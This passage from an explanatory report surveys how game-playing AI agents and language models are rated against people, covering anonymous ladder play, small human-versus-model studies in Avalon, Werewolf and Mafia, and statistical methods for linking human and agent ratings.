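On a ladder, people already have ratings from games they played for their own reasons, so an evaluator only has to add the agent. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes how DeepMind did this with AlphaStar, its agent for the real-time war game StarCraft II. AlphaStar played under anonymous account names on Battle.net, the game's official online service.

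StarCraft players play as one of three races, and DeepMind trained a separate agent for each. An early version, trained only to imitate people, played 30 games per race and reached an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of human players. The final version reached 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. These ratings put it above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 active ranked players on the European server.

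A Battle.net point represents a smaller difference in skill than an Elo point. Blizzard, the game's publisher, told the researchers that a player's chance of winning is approximately Φ(lead/568), where Φ is again the area under the bell curve. A 400-point lead therefore means a 76% chance of winning, the same as a 200-point lead in Elo.

Vinyals and colleagues rated the final version of AlphaStar by treating each opponent's ladder rating as fixed and finding the AlphaStar rating that made its results most likely, instead of using the rating that Battle.net displayed. To check the method, they applied it to the last 200 games of the professional player Dario Wünsch and got 6,334. The average rating that Battle.net reported for him was 6,336.

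The final version of AlphaStar played only 30 games with each race. Even if all its opponents had matched its skill, each rating would have a standard error of about 130 points. The 213-point gap between Terran and Zerg could be due to chance, but AlphaStar's lead over ordinary players is far too large to be.

Keeping the agent anonymous was difficult. Scientific American reported that some players noticed three accounts that had played the same number of games over a similar period. They saw actions in the replays that a person could hardly have performed. This happened after 50 games with an intermediate version, and the researchers stopped that test while the version's rating was still rising. They spread the final version's games over several accounts to make the agent harder to spot.

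AlphaStar also played only people who had opted in to the experiment, although most players had. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that games played under these conditions do not directly measure how well it would do against people who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses.

Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, entered their agent SearchBot anonymously in 116 Diplomacy games on webDiplomacy. It won 16, drew 43 and lost 57, for an average score of 26.6% with a standard error of 3.2. The site's players use a semi-official rating called Ghost-Rating, which resembles Elo and adjusts for opponents' strength. SearchBot's Ghost-Rating was 183.4, which ranked it 17th of 901 no-press players.

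The rating behind that rank is an average over several versions of SearchBot, much as a person's rating may cover a period of learning. The games ran over three months, usually with 24 hours for each turn, and during that time Gray and colleagues fixed serious bugs, improved the algorithm and updated the model. They also merged the results from SearchBot's different accounts.

SearchBot's rating of 183.4 and Diplodocus-High's 181 come from different rating systems, so they can't be compared directly. SearchBot's success on the ladder did not carry over to other opponents. When Bakhtin and colleagues later put its published version in games with mostly newer agents, it averaged only 7%, half of what an average player would get.

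A ladder can estimate where an agent stands among the people on that ladder, and two agents on the same ladder can be compared even if they never play each other. The estimate depends on who plays there. The top 2% of no-press players on one website are not the top 2% of everyone who plays Diplomacy, and people who have never tried the game are not included.

Many ladders also match players of similar strength, so an agent's raw win rate is almost useless as a measure of skill without its opponents' ratings. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) makes this point about Pokémon Showdown, a website where people battle with teams of Pokémon. An earlier language-model agent, PokéLLMon, had won 49% of its games there. Matching is so close that almost any player not far below human level will win about half the time, so this result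 doesn't show that PokéLLMon had average human ability.

Ladder ratings go up and down by chance, so it matters which rating an evaluator reports. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) describes an agent that plays Pokémon by searching for good moves. The agent played 75 best-of-three sets on the Showdown ladder from each of two new accounts. The first account climbed from 1000 to a peak of 1492, which put it in the top 500 for its format, but it dropped out within ten sets. Both accounts kept returning to ratings between 1350 and 1400, and the researchers gave that range as the agent's strength.

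The win record supports their choice. The agent won 89 of its 150 sets (59%) against opponents with an average rating of about 1320. That win rate corresponds to a lead of 65 points, or a rating of about 1385. Allowing for chance, the record is consistent with ratings from about 1330 to 1440, so the peak of 1492 would have been an overestimate.

The second run used a version with more computation. This version had won about 60% of its games against the first in the researchers' own tests, but it showed no noticeable advantage on the ladder. There were so few games that a modest improvement could have gone undetected. An agent's advantage over an earlier version of itself may also be smaller against people.

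### Mixed lists with language models

Language-model agents have also been rated on human ladders. *PokéChamp* (2025) presents an agent that uses a language model to suggest moves, predict the opponent's replies and judge the resulting positions. In September 2024 the agent played 50 games on the Showdown ladder and reached a rating above 1300. It lost some games by running out of time. Excluding those, the researchers estimated its rating at 1300 to 1500, which would put it between the top 30% and the top 10% of players.

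The adjusted estimate is a reasonable guess at how well the agent chooses moves, but its human opponents also had to keep to the time limit, so a list of who wins on the ladder should count the timeouts. The same researchers then placed other programs on the human scale using their results against PokéChamp, without entering them on the ladder. For instance, PokéChamp beat a program called Abyssal 84% of the time, which corresponds to a rating gap of 288 points. If PokéChamp's rating is between 1300 and 1500, Abyssal's should be between about 1010 and 1210.

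Some small websites now let anyone play against language models. GameTheAI's *Open Beta Status* covers 805 matches in five simple games, including tic-tac-toe and Connect 4. People won 96% of the matches. The site's Elo list puts Claude Opus 4.5 first with a rating of 1050, although it had won only 20% of its 25 matches. If none of those matches were draws, the model was about 240 points weaker than its human opponents, but readers cannot tell this from the rating. Matches against people produce a mixed list only if the people are rated too. The maker of Turing League, a newer site, promises on Product Hunt that people and models will play under the same rules and share one public leaderboard.

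The largest lists of language models still don't include people, partly for practical reasons. In the poker contest run by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, ten models played 900,000 hands and the harness allowed up to an hour for each action, conditions that few people would accept.

A ladder test would be even harder in a game that requires conversation. AlphaStar, SearchBot and the Pokémon agents played games that did not require them to talk, and some players still recognised AlphaStar. An agent in Werewolf has to speak in every round, which gives the other players far more chances to recognise it. People who know they are facing an agent may trust it less or join forces against it.

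## How do language models fare against people, and on what terms?

Few studies have let people and language models play each other, and most are small. People easily beat the models in a strategy game and a team shooter, while GPT-4o beat people in a guessing game. In Avalon and Werewolf, people and agents usually shared teams, so it is hard to say who beat whom.

### Avalon and Werewolf

Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, tested an agent called GRAIL in six-player Avalon, with four Good players and two Evil ones. GRAIL plays only on the Good side and combines a language model with a probabilistic model trained on more than 100,000 games from Avalon websites. The probabilistic model uses the votes and mission results to estimate how likely each player is to be Evil. The language model reads the chat and judges whether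 each estimate should rise, fall or stay the same. GRAIL then approves a proposed team only if every member is more likely to be Good than Evil. The language model also writes GRAIL's chat messages.

In the human test, 44 students took part in 15 sessions, nearly always three at a time. Two students played Evil, and the third played Good alongside three agents. Each group played one game with GRAIL and one with agents run by o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The Good side won 10 of the 15 games with GRAIL (67%) and 4 of the 15 with o4-mini (27%). The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054), and a Bayesian analysis gave a 96.7% probability that GRAIL was really the better agent. (Rahimirad and colleagues also give a 95% credible interval of 0.48 to 0.94, without stating which quantity it covers.)

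The researchers describe GRAIL as the first language agent to defeat people in a controlled study. But no group played with four people on the Good side, so nobody knows how often the students would have won without agents. If four students would also have won two thirds of their games, GRAIL was no better than a student. GRAIL's win rate also depended heavily on its opponents. In games among agents, a full GRAIL team won 90% of its games against Evil players run by o4-mini but only 45% against those run by a method called ReCon.

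Comparisons within the human games are more informative. GRAIL judged proposed teams more accurately than people did (p = 0.007). The Evil players, who did not know that agents were present, also rated GRAIL's comments as more helpful than the human Good player's (3.88 against 3.57 out of 5).

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CaM-Wolf*, had one person play Werewolf with four agents. Their agent, also called CaM-Wolf, is built on Qwen2.5-72B, processes video of the person speaking, and replies through an animated face. Sixteen volunteers each played five games against agents drawn at random from CaM-Wolf and four rival designs. CaM-Wolf won 46.8% of its games, the people won 45.2%, and the weakest design, ReAct, won 20%.

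Zhang and colleagues give no intervals. With 80 games, the people's win rate would be uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way, so the difference of 1.6 points between them and CaM-Wolf means very little. (No whole number of wins out of 80 comes to 45.2%, so the researchers may have left some games out.)

The differences in votes were much larger. A ReAct agent received an average of 0.88 votes per game from the person, out of a possible 1, while a CaM-Wolf agent received 0.05. The volunteers evidently found CaM-Wolf far less suspicious. However, the person could vote for only one player, so CaM-Wolf probably benefited from playing alongside agents that aroused suspicion more easily.

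In *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) had one person play Werewolf with seven language models. Twelve of their 20 recruits met the entry requirements. The person's side won seven of ten games when the person was on the good team and eight of ten when the person was a wolf. When models filled every seat, the corresponding line-ups had won 90% of games as the good team and 45% as wolves. People may be better wolves and worse villagers than models, but ten games per side are too few to rule out chance. The person also always had at least one model as a teammate.

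### A guessing game, two battles and a tournament

In *Guess vs. AI*, players ask questions to identify a target. Tinke and von Mentlen (2025) report in *Human vs LLM* that GPT-4o won 63.5% of 85 games against people and needed 9 questions, compared with 17 for people. They credit the model's systematic reasoning and call for more research on socially more complex tasks.

People did much better at CivMini, a small war game on a 7-by-7 grid. Three of the researchers behind *RuleSmith* (2026), a project that uses language models to balance game rules, each played 40 games, split between two versions of the open model InternVL3.5. They won 55 of 60 games against the 2-billion-parameter version and 48 of 60 against the 8-billion-parameter version. Both versions are very small by current standards.

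*Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (Hösch, Sestini and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at the games company Electronic Arts on a two-against-two shooter in which a team wins by holding a zone for eight seconds in total. Google's open model Gemma 3 27B chose one of four tactics for each of its two fighters about twice a second, and separately trained networks handled movement and shooting. Fifteen people took part. The system won 25.6% of 90 games against human teams, while a hand-written program won 13.3% and a single trained network 1.1%.

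Human strategies also outperformed those of language models in the Colonel Blotto tournament reported in *Not Yet* (2026), even when the tournament contained equal numbers of both. In Colonel Blotto, players divide a fixed force among several battlefields, and the larger force wins each one. The models' allocations were legal and plausible but poorly suited to what the other players did.

The table gives the results with 95% intervals. Where the researchers gave none, the intervals come from the Wilson method, which works reasonably well for small samples. All the intervals treat games as independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

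| Study | Game and opponent | People | Games | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahimirad and colleagues | Avalon, GRAIL | 44 | 15 | Agents' side won 67% (42–85%) |
| Rahimirad and colleagues | Avalon, o4-mini | the same 44 | 15 | Agents' side won 27% (11–52%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Werewolf, CaM-Wolf and four other designs | 16 | up to 80 | People won 45% (35–56%) |
| He and colleagues | Werewolf, person on the good team | 12 in all | 10 | Person's side won 70% (40–89%) |
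| He and colleagues | Werewolf, person as a wolf | 12 in all | 10 | Person's side won 80% (49–94%) |
| Tinke and von Mentlen | Guess vs. AI, GPT-4o | not given | 85 | Model won 64% (53–73%) |
| *RuleSmith* | CivMini, InternVL3.5 2B | 3 | 60 | People won 92% (82–96%) |
| *RuleSmith* | CivMini, InternVL3.5 8B | the same 3 | 60 | People won 80% (68–88%) |
| Hösch and colleagues | Team shooter, Gemma 3 27B with trained networks | 15 | 90 | Agents won 26% (18–35%) |

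### Who is harder to catch?

Kao and colleagues compared people and models without having them play each other. They took 35 Mafia games among GPT-4o agents and 28 among people, whom an earlier research team had recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They removed revealed roles from the transcripts, then asked GPT-4-Turbo to name the two mafia players in each game. If GPT-4-Turbo fails more often on one set of games, the mafia in that set presumably hid better.

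The detector found at least one of the two mafia players in 52% of the readings of model games and 59% of the readings of human games. It found both players in 8% of the readings of model games and 13% of the readings of human games. Kao and colleagues concluded that the models were better than people at deceiving.

The evidence for this is weak. The detector read each game once for each day it lasted, which gave 111 readings of model games and 87 of human games. Even if all these readings were independent, the 95% interval for the 6-point difference would run from about −8 to +20 points. Random guessing would also have done slightly better on the human games (40%) than on the model games (38%). On the first day, the detector caught a mafia player in 31% of model games and 46% of human games. By the fourth day, it caught one in 78% of model games and 63% of human games, but only nine model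 games and eight human games lasted that long.

The transcripts also differed greatly in length. Messages averaged 110 words in the model games and 6 in the human games, and a typical model game contained about 29,500 words, compared with about 430 for a typical human game. Kao and colleagues thought the long transcripts had not overwhelmed the detector, because it became more accurate as it read more days. But later days also add votes and killings, and these clues could have improved its accuracy even if the length hurt it.

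The innocent players also affect how hard it is to detect the mafia. In the model games, one model played every role, so the mafia and the bystanders probably sounded alike. People have more varied styles, and a nervous or unusually quiet liar may stand out. A low detection rate could therefore result from similarity among the players rather than from skilled lying.

Rahimirad and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that people deceive better than the agents do. They inferred this because GRAIL became confident about which agents were Evil but stayed less certain about Evil people, even though its probabilistic model was trained on games from Avalon websites. Perhaps models hide their role well in what they say but reveal it through votes and missions, which GRAIL relies on heavily. Nobody has tested this, and the two studies used different games and models.

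### The terms of play

The people in these studies ranged from complete beginners to researchers who had built the game. Two of the 16 CaM-Wolf volunteers knew nothing about Werewolf, and Rahimirad and colleagues describe their students as novices. The *RuleSmith* players were testing their own game, but most of the models' wins against them came in a player's first few games, before that player had paid attention to the scoring rules. Newcomers who played only once or twice would probably have lost more often.

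Pay could affect how hard people try. Rahimirad and colleagues gave every participant a $10 gift card, while the *RuleSmith* players received nothing. None of these studies compared different payments, so the size of the effect is unknown. But lack of effort can be a problem. Kao and colleagues discarded 16 of the 44 human Mafia games in the original collection because players had failed to vote or had technical trouble, and an agent could beat such players just by taking part properly.

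The form of conversation also matters. CaM-Wolf and GRAIL both played in turns. Kao and colleagues argue that turn-taking may help agents and that it prevents the quick exchanges of normal human conversation, so they let their agents decide when to speak. But free chat could give agents a different advantage, because they write so fast. With two and a half minutes of discussion per day, the GPT-4o agents together produced roughly 3,700 words a minute, which is more than any person could read. He and colleagues limited the length of their models' messages so that wordiness would not decide the games, and free chat with people would need a similar limit.

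Response time can determine which model people face. Rahimirad and colleagues considered DeepSeek-R1 the stronger reasoner, but they used o4-mini because DeepSeek-R1 was too slow and unreliable for live play, with turns averaging about 85 seconds in their tests. In games among agents, Good teams run by DeepSeek-R1 had won 71% of the time, and those run by o4-mini 40%. GRAIL's 40-point lead over its rival in the human games might therefore have been much smaller if people had been willing to wait. In the shooter, Hösch and colleagues instructed Gemma to answer instantly and without reasoning, so its 25.6% win rate is weak evidence of what it could do with time to think.

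People may play differently if they know who is a machine, so Rahimirad and colleagues tried to hide their agents. They ran two groups at once, so that six people sat in the lab for what looked like a single six-player game. They also instructed the agents to type informally, like college students, and added delays of five to seven seconds to imitate typing. Some participants still noticed that they were talking to machines. In CaM-Wolf, the animated faces must have made it obvious. None of these studies compared hidden agents with openly identified ones, so it is unclear how hiding them affects win rates. The models could also recognize a person, since someone who types six words at a time is easy to pick out among seven talkative models.

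The harness can give agents help that people don't get. In CivMini, the models received strategic advice suited to the current position, while the people had only the rulebook. If a model proposed an illegal action, the software replaced it with a legal one. The people won anyway, which makes their advantage more impressive. In the shooter, the software gave the agents the direction and distance of the zone, which the people had to find for themselves. One participant complained that the opponents "always knew where it was".

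GRAIL depends even more on its harness. It still won 75% of its games against other agents with the language model's judgements switched off and only a small 8-billion-parameter model writing the messages. Its record against people therefore mostly reflects the whole system and is poor evidence about any particular language model.

### Results that go out of date

Most of these human results concern models that newer ones have since overtaken. In a July 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues still used GPT-4o, released in May 2024, for several of CaM-Wolf's rivals. Research with people takes time because researchers have to recruit players, schedule games and analyse the results. Patel's Clocktower games needed no human players, only about $20,000 worth of model use.

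Patel's ratings show how quickly such results can become outdated. GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, is rated 430 points above Claude Opus 4.6, from February of that year. A person who could beat Opus 4.6 in 80% of games would be rated 241 points above it. If the gap between the models carried over to games against people, that person would be 189 points below Astra and would win only about 25% of games against it.

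Another of Patel's games shows the kind of trick an older model can fall for. Claude Opus 5.5 played the evil team and Opus 4.6 the good team, which included a Saint. If the village executes the Saint, evil wins at once. The good players had correctly identified the Demon, but one evil player had the power to take over as Demon if the first one died. This player joined the accusers and proposed that if the game continued after the execution, the village should execute the Saint next. The Saint called this a "fair deal", even though the game was bound to continue because there would be a new Demon.

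No published study seems to have tested people against GPT-6 Astra, or any other leading model of late 2026, in a hidden-role game. The closest evidence comes from games that people and models play separately. The research organisation Epoch AI uses *Earthborne Rangers*, a board game that takes an experienced person two to four hours. Players accumulate fatigue, which shortens each day in the game. In earlier tests, random play added 3.5 points of fatigue per round, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both averaged 2.1, which was still closer to random play than to expert play. Their scores barely changed with practice. After Astra's release, Epoch AI reported that frontier models on average scored above the median person and occasionally matched the best.

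OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a similar result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzles whose rules and goals players must work out for themselves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. These results make it unsafe to assume that people would still beat the best models at strategy games. But the puzzles involve no deception, so a model could be excellent at them without being able to fool a group of people.

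It is also uncertain how far progress against other models carries over to people. In CivMini, it seems to have carried over fairly well. The larger InternVL model beat the smaller one in 78.5% of their games, a lead of 225 points. Their results against people put the gap at 176 points, with a standard error of about 100, so the two estimates are consistent. In the shooter, however, the hand-written program won 51.5% of its 1,000 games against the Gemma system, which won 46.4%, yet the Gemma system beat people almost twice as often as the program did. Several players noticed that the program's fighters always ran for a health pack when their health fell to a certain level, a habit that people could exploit more easily than Gemma could.

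## How can ratings be joined when people and agents rarely meet?

Most records that include both people and agents will contain many games between agents, some between people, and very few between people and agents. Whether such a record supports a single scale depends less on the number of games than on who played whom and who won.

### A network of wins

Bradley–Terry ratings are finite only if, however the players are split into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the other. Zermelo proved this in 1929 and Ford in 1957. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) also states the condition using a graph in which each player is a point and an arrow runs from A to B whenever A has beaten B. It must be possible to get from any player to every other player by following the arrows.

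Suppose people play each other at a club and agents play each other in a lab, with plenty of upsets in both places. One win by any person over any agent, plus one win by any agent over any person, is then enough to give a finite estimate of the offset between the two groups' ratings. That estimate is nearly useless, though, because two games with one win each leave a standard error of about 250 points.

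When people play only agents, each person's sole link to the network is through those agents, so each person also needs at least one win and one loss to get a finite rating. A person with a 20% chance of winning each game has a 33% chance of losing all of the first five, which would leave them without a finite rating. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* includes a proof that the chance of this failure shrinks exponentially with the number of games per pair. For example, an agent that wins 95% of its games against a person has a 36% chance of winning all of the first 20, but only a 0.6% chance of winning all of the first 100.

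Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, worked out what the fit predicts when the condition fails. If people and agents have never met, the fitted chance that a given agent beats a given person can be anything from 0 to 1. If they have met and the agents won every time, the fitted chance is exactly 1, even for pairs that never played. For example, if the only game between the two groups is one that an agent won against a club member, the fitted chance that even the weakest agent beats the club champion is 1.

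Ordinary software may not flag either problem. When the agents have won every game, the calculation keeps pushing the groups apart until it reaches its iteration limit, so the reported lead depends on when it stopped. When the groups have never met, Zermelo's method converges normally within each group and the list looks fine, but the gap between the groups comes entirely from the starting strengths. Butler and Whelan's remedy is to trace the routes between players before fitting, which takes little computing time.

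Fixing one player's rating does not put two unlinked groups on the same scale, because each group has its own unknown level and the fixed rating settles only one of them. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) shows that the same condition on the network applies under almost any way of choosing the zero.

### When a prior supplies the answer

A prior makes every rating finite, as it did for the people with few games in the Diplomacy tournament run by Bakhtin and colleagues. It can also hide a lack of evidence. If people and agents have never met, the games can't show how the two groups compare, but a prior centred on the same value for everybody pulls both groups towards that value and makes the average person's rating about equal to the average agent's.

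When results are one-sided, the estimated rating gap depends heavily on the width of the prior. Suppose the agents have won all 40 cross-play games, and the evaluator puts a bell-curve prior, centred on zero, directly on the agents' rating lead. For these same games, the most probable lead is about 500 points if the prior's standard deviation is 200 points, about 690 if it is 400, and about 890 if it is 800.

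A 40–0 record is still good evidence that the agents are stronger. An agent would need to win about 93% of its games to have a 5% chance of such a run, so the evaluator can report a lead of at least about 440 points without giving an upper limit.

Less extreme versions of this are common. In *SOCIALGYM*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) rated ten language models at 22 social games, using a fit that pulls ratings towards 1000. They note that ratings for single games, which rest on 54 to 90 plays per model, stay closer to 1000 than the overall ratings, which rest on about 1,000 plays per model.

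### How uncertain is the offset?

Now suppose that both groups are well measured internally and only the offset is in doubt. The standard-error formula for a lead between two players applies to the offset too, with cross-play games as the only ones that count:

| Cross-play games | Each side wins 50% | Agents win 80% | Agents win 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35 points | 43 points | 80 points |
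| 400 | 17 points | 22 points | 40 points |
| 1,600 | 9 points | 11 points | 20 points |

These figures assume that each person does as well against agents as their rating among people predicts. If some people are unusually good or bad at playing agents, the real error is larger, especially when only a few people took part.

Thousands more games among agents barely reduce the error in the estimated offset between human and agent ratings, because the results of those games depend only on the rating gaps between agents.

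*Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) treats the pool as an electrical circuit, with a resistor between each pair of players who have met, and proves that the error of the ratings grows with the square root of the resistance. More games on a link lower its resistance, and alternative routes between two players lower the resistance between them. The resistances of links in a chain add up. When only a few cross-play games join two groups, the link between the groups has high resistance, and more games within either group don't lower it.

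For example, suppose a person is linked to a clubmate with a standard error of 20 points, the clubmate to an agent by 100 even games, which give an error of 35 points, and that agent to a second agent with an error of 10 points. The squares of the errors add, so the person's rating relative to the second agent has an error of about 41 points. Ten times as many games between the agents would reduce this to 40, while twice as many games between the clubmate and the first agent would reduce it to 33. Hendrickx and colleagues also prove that no method of analysis can do much better than the resistance allows.

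The ratings of two groups that rarely play each other can drift far apart, as chess on Lichess shows. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a chess-playing neural network that earned a blitz rating of 2299 when it played mostly other programs, and 2895 when it accepted games only from people. The paper attributes this partly to people seldom playing bots, which in effect splits the server into two somewhat miscalibrated pools. The two ratings rest on 228 and 174 games, far too many for chance to explain a gap of 596 points.

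Some of the gap might be a real difference in how well the network does against each kind of opponent, since a program will exploit small tactical mistakes that many people would miss. Separating this effect from a faulty offset would take results from several different networks. If all of them gained about 600 points on moving from bots to people, the offset would be the likely cause, whereas very different gains would suggest an effect of playing style.

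An agent's rating on a server full of people may not come from games against people. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), the study's Lichess bots played only other bots, and so few of those were weak that the weakest of the study's bots kept meeting the same opponents.

### Anchors in chess

If people and agents can't play each other, both can play the same third party. The offset between their ratings then combines the errors of two comparisons instead of one. If each group plays 100 games against the third party, with a 90% win rate in both sets, each comparison has a standard error of 58 points and the offset has a standard error of 82.

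Using an anchor also requires the assumption that it is equally strong, in rating terms, against both groups. If it plays 100 points better against people than against agents, the offset will be wrong by 100 points however many games there are. (Cyclic results are an extreme form of this failure.)

The assumption seems to hold fairly well among language models. He, Zhou and Sap re-estimated each model's overall SOCIALGYM rating separately against strong, middling and weak opponents, and the ratings changed by only 8 points on average. But all of those opponents were models, and the assumption may not hold for people.

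The Stockfish calibration by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues is the most developed example of an anchor for language models. However, Stockfish's lower levels make a different mixture of mistakes from people with the same rating. According to *Mixture of Masters* (2026), these levels search as deeply as the strong ones but, by design, choose a worse move more often. The engine may therefore play several excellent moves in a row and then give up a piece for nothing. A language model that is good at detecting sudden blunders could do better against the engine than against a person with the same rating.

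The ratings of the Stockfish levels are also approximate. *Mixture of Masters* gives about 1320 for level 0, 1468 for level 1, 2204 for level 5 and at least 3200 for level 20, and warns that these values change with the hardware, the version and the time control. They came from tournaments in which Stockfish played itself, so calling level 0 an intermediate amateur assumes that someone has already linked the engine scale to the human one. *Giraffe* (2015), a paper about an earlier chess engine, said that there were too few games between engines and officially rated people to link the two scales accurately, even though people and machines had by then played each other at chess for decades.

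The calibration becomes less reliable outside the range of the engine levels for the same reason that one-sided cross-play does. A model that loses every game to the weakest level gets only an upper bound on its rating. *LLM CHESS* (2025) used the Dragon 1 engine, whose lowest five levels are rated from 250 to 750, and rated OpenAI's o3, at its low reasoning setting, at about 758. Chessdom reported an estimated human rating of 1686 for o3 the same year. The two tests used different harnesses as well as different calibrations, so it is unknown how much of the 928-point difference comes from the calibration.

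An anchor that has played many people is probably a better choice. *ChessArena* (2025) uses Maia-1100, one of a family of engines trained to play at particular human levels. Despite its name, it is rated about 1600 on human chess sites, perhaps because imitating many players at once smooths out their individual blunders. The evaluator should use the rating that the engine earned against people, not the level that its designers aimed for. Although Maia's moves are human-like, language models may still find it easier or harder to beat than a person with the same rating.

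### The random player

Werewolf has no engine like Stockfish or Maia to use as an anchor, but a player that picks legal moves at random works as one in almost any game. It is free to run and never improves, and no company can withdraw it.

He, Zhou and Sap added a random player to their games and fixed its rating at 1000. In two-player and team games, it filled the whole opposing side, and each model played against it 15 times per game. In five free-for-all games, it took only one seat and models took the others, because a model surrounded by random players would have had nobody to negotiate with. Every model rated above the random player across all the competitive games combined.

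The median model led random play by 205 points in the hidden-role games, 99 in the economic games, and 10 in simple games such as rock-paper-scissors. In rock-paper-scissors, even a perfect player would show no lead, because no strategy can beat a random opponent in the long run. A 200-point lead over random play therefore doesn't represent the same level of ability in every game, and neither does a rating of 1000.

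Within one game, the random player could still link people to agents if both groups played against it. This assumes that a player's lead over random play predicts results against real opponents, which is doubtful for competent players. A villager can do well against random Werewolves by noticing that they talk and vote nonsensically, but this is poor evidence that the villager can spot a careful liar.

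Strong players also win too often for the estimate to be precise. If people and agents each won 99 of 100 games against the random player, the estimated offset would be zero with a standard error of about 250 points. *LLM CHESS* had a milder form of this problem. Its best models scored at least 90% against a random player, so the researchers used Dragon 1 as the opponent instead to separate those models.

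The rating an evaluator gives the random player can also be arbitrary. chessbenchllm, a website that rates language models at chess, ties its list to Lichess ratings through Maia engines and a random mover. It sets the random mover at 400 because that is the lowest possible rating. If the random mover's true strength were far below 400, models near the bottom of the list would be rated too high.

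Using two or more anchors gives some protection against a misleading one. If the offsets they imply differ by more than estimation error can explain, at least one anchor is misleading. A few direct games between people and agents are a better check.

### Which games to play next

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues gave every pair of models the same number of games, and say that this wastes computing on lopsided matches. They hope to build a scheduler that assigns more games to pairs whose order is unclear. A scheduler could, for instance, pick the pair whose estimated win rate would gain the most precision from one more game. For equally even pairs, an extra game after the first 10 reduces the error in that estimate over 900 times as much as an extra game after the first 1,000. In a mixed pool, this rule would schedule more games between people and agents who have rarely played each other. A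 scheduler that only tried to settle the order at the top of the list might keep pairing the two best agents indefinitely.

How precisely two players can be compared depends on who plays whom as well as on the number of games. Suppose 16 players form a line, and each plays 100 games against each neighbour. If all the games are evenly matched, the rating gap between the players at the two ends, who are 15 links apart, has a standard error of about 135 points. With the same 1,500 games, 15 of the players could each play the sixteenth 100 times instead. Any two of those 15 would then be two links apart, and the standard error of their rating gap would be about 49 points. Online ladders match players of similar strength, which makes games even but tends to produce a network more like the line. A few games between players of different levels reduce the number of links between distant players.

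Human games are scarce and games between agents are easy to run, so it is better to have people play an agent they can often beat and then link that agent to stronger ones. Suppose the strongest agent wins 95% of its games against people, while an older agent is about even with them. If people played 100 games against the strongest agent, its rating relative to theirs would have an error of 80 points. If they played those games against the older agent instead, the error in the older agent's rating would be 35 points. Another 10,000 games between the two agents would then give the strongest agent's rating a total error of only 36 points.

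This makes much better use of people's time, but only if the gap between the agents is the same against people. It was not the same in the team shooter tested by Hösch and colleagues, where a hand-written program narrowly beat the language-model system but did much worse against people. A sensible compromise would be to have people play 20 of their 100 games against the strong agent. If the ratings are right, people should win about one of those games. If they win six, which would happen by chance about once in 3,000 tries, the indirect link is wrong.

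### When models are withdrawn

Companies retire models every few months, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues warn that this turnover can break up the network of matches. The old games remain a valid record of the players in them, but nobody can add to them, so a retired model that only a few games connect to other players will stay weakly connected.

The worst case is that the only model people have played with becomes unavailable before it plays any of its successors. The human results then can't be compared with those of newer models. For example, the Avalon students played alongside agents run by o4-mini. Without more games involving o4-mini or the same students, the Avalon results can't place a newer model on the same scale as the students.

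New models can be kept on the same scale as people if each one plays enough games against the model it replaces. Suppose people play 100 evenly matched games against one model, and four generations of successors follow. If each successor plays only 100 games against its predecessor, the error of the newest model's rating relative to people grows from 35 points to 78. With 5,000 games per pair, it grows only to 36, and these games need no people. The evaluator has to run them while both models are available and keep the rules and the harness the same. A rule change, like the one that made Game Arena's Werewolf harder for the village, could also alter the rating gaps between players.

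Volunteers also leave, and the next group may be better or worse than the last. An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and keep, could serve as a lasting anchor for rating both people and agents. Evaluators could save one version with its prompts and settings, have every new agent play it, and include it in every new study with people. The anchor would become less useful once the best players beat it in nearly every game, so evaluators would need to add a stronger one before then and have the two play each other.

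## What if the results form cycles?

Suppose people win 70% of their games against a language model, the model wins 70% of its games against a scripted bot, and the bot wins 70% of its games against people. This could happen if the bot has an opening trick that works on most people but not on the model, while people have learned that the model acts as if almost any promise will be kept. No list of ratings can reproduce these results, because people would have to be rated above the model, the model above the bot, and the bot above people.

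A 70% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 147 Elo points. On a single scale, people's lead over the model, the model's lead over the bot and the bot's lead over people must add up to zero, because the sum starts and ends at people's rating. Here each lead is about 147 points, so they add up to 442. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) prove in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that Elo ratings can exactly reproduce a table of win rates if and only if this sum is zero for every trio of players.

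### The schedule decides who comes first

If every pair plays the same number of games, then people, the model and the bot each win half of their games. Bradley–Terry gives all three the same rating and predicts 50% for every pairing, which is wrong by 20 percentage points each time.

Now suppose the model and the bot play 100 games against each other, because those games need no human players, and each plays 10 against people. The model wins 73 of its 110 games, the bot wins 37 of 110, and people win 10 of 20. The best fit puts the model 62 points above people and people 62 points above the bot. It predicts that the model beats people 59% of the time, but the model wins only 30% of those games. Its prediction for the model against the bot, the pair that played most of the games, is 67%, close to the true 70%.

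Moving the 100 games to a different pair changes the order again:

| Pair that plays 100 games | People | Model | Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (10 games each) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
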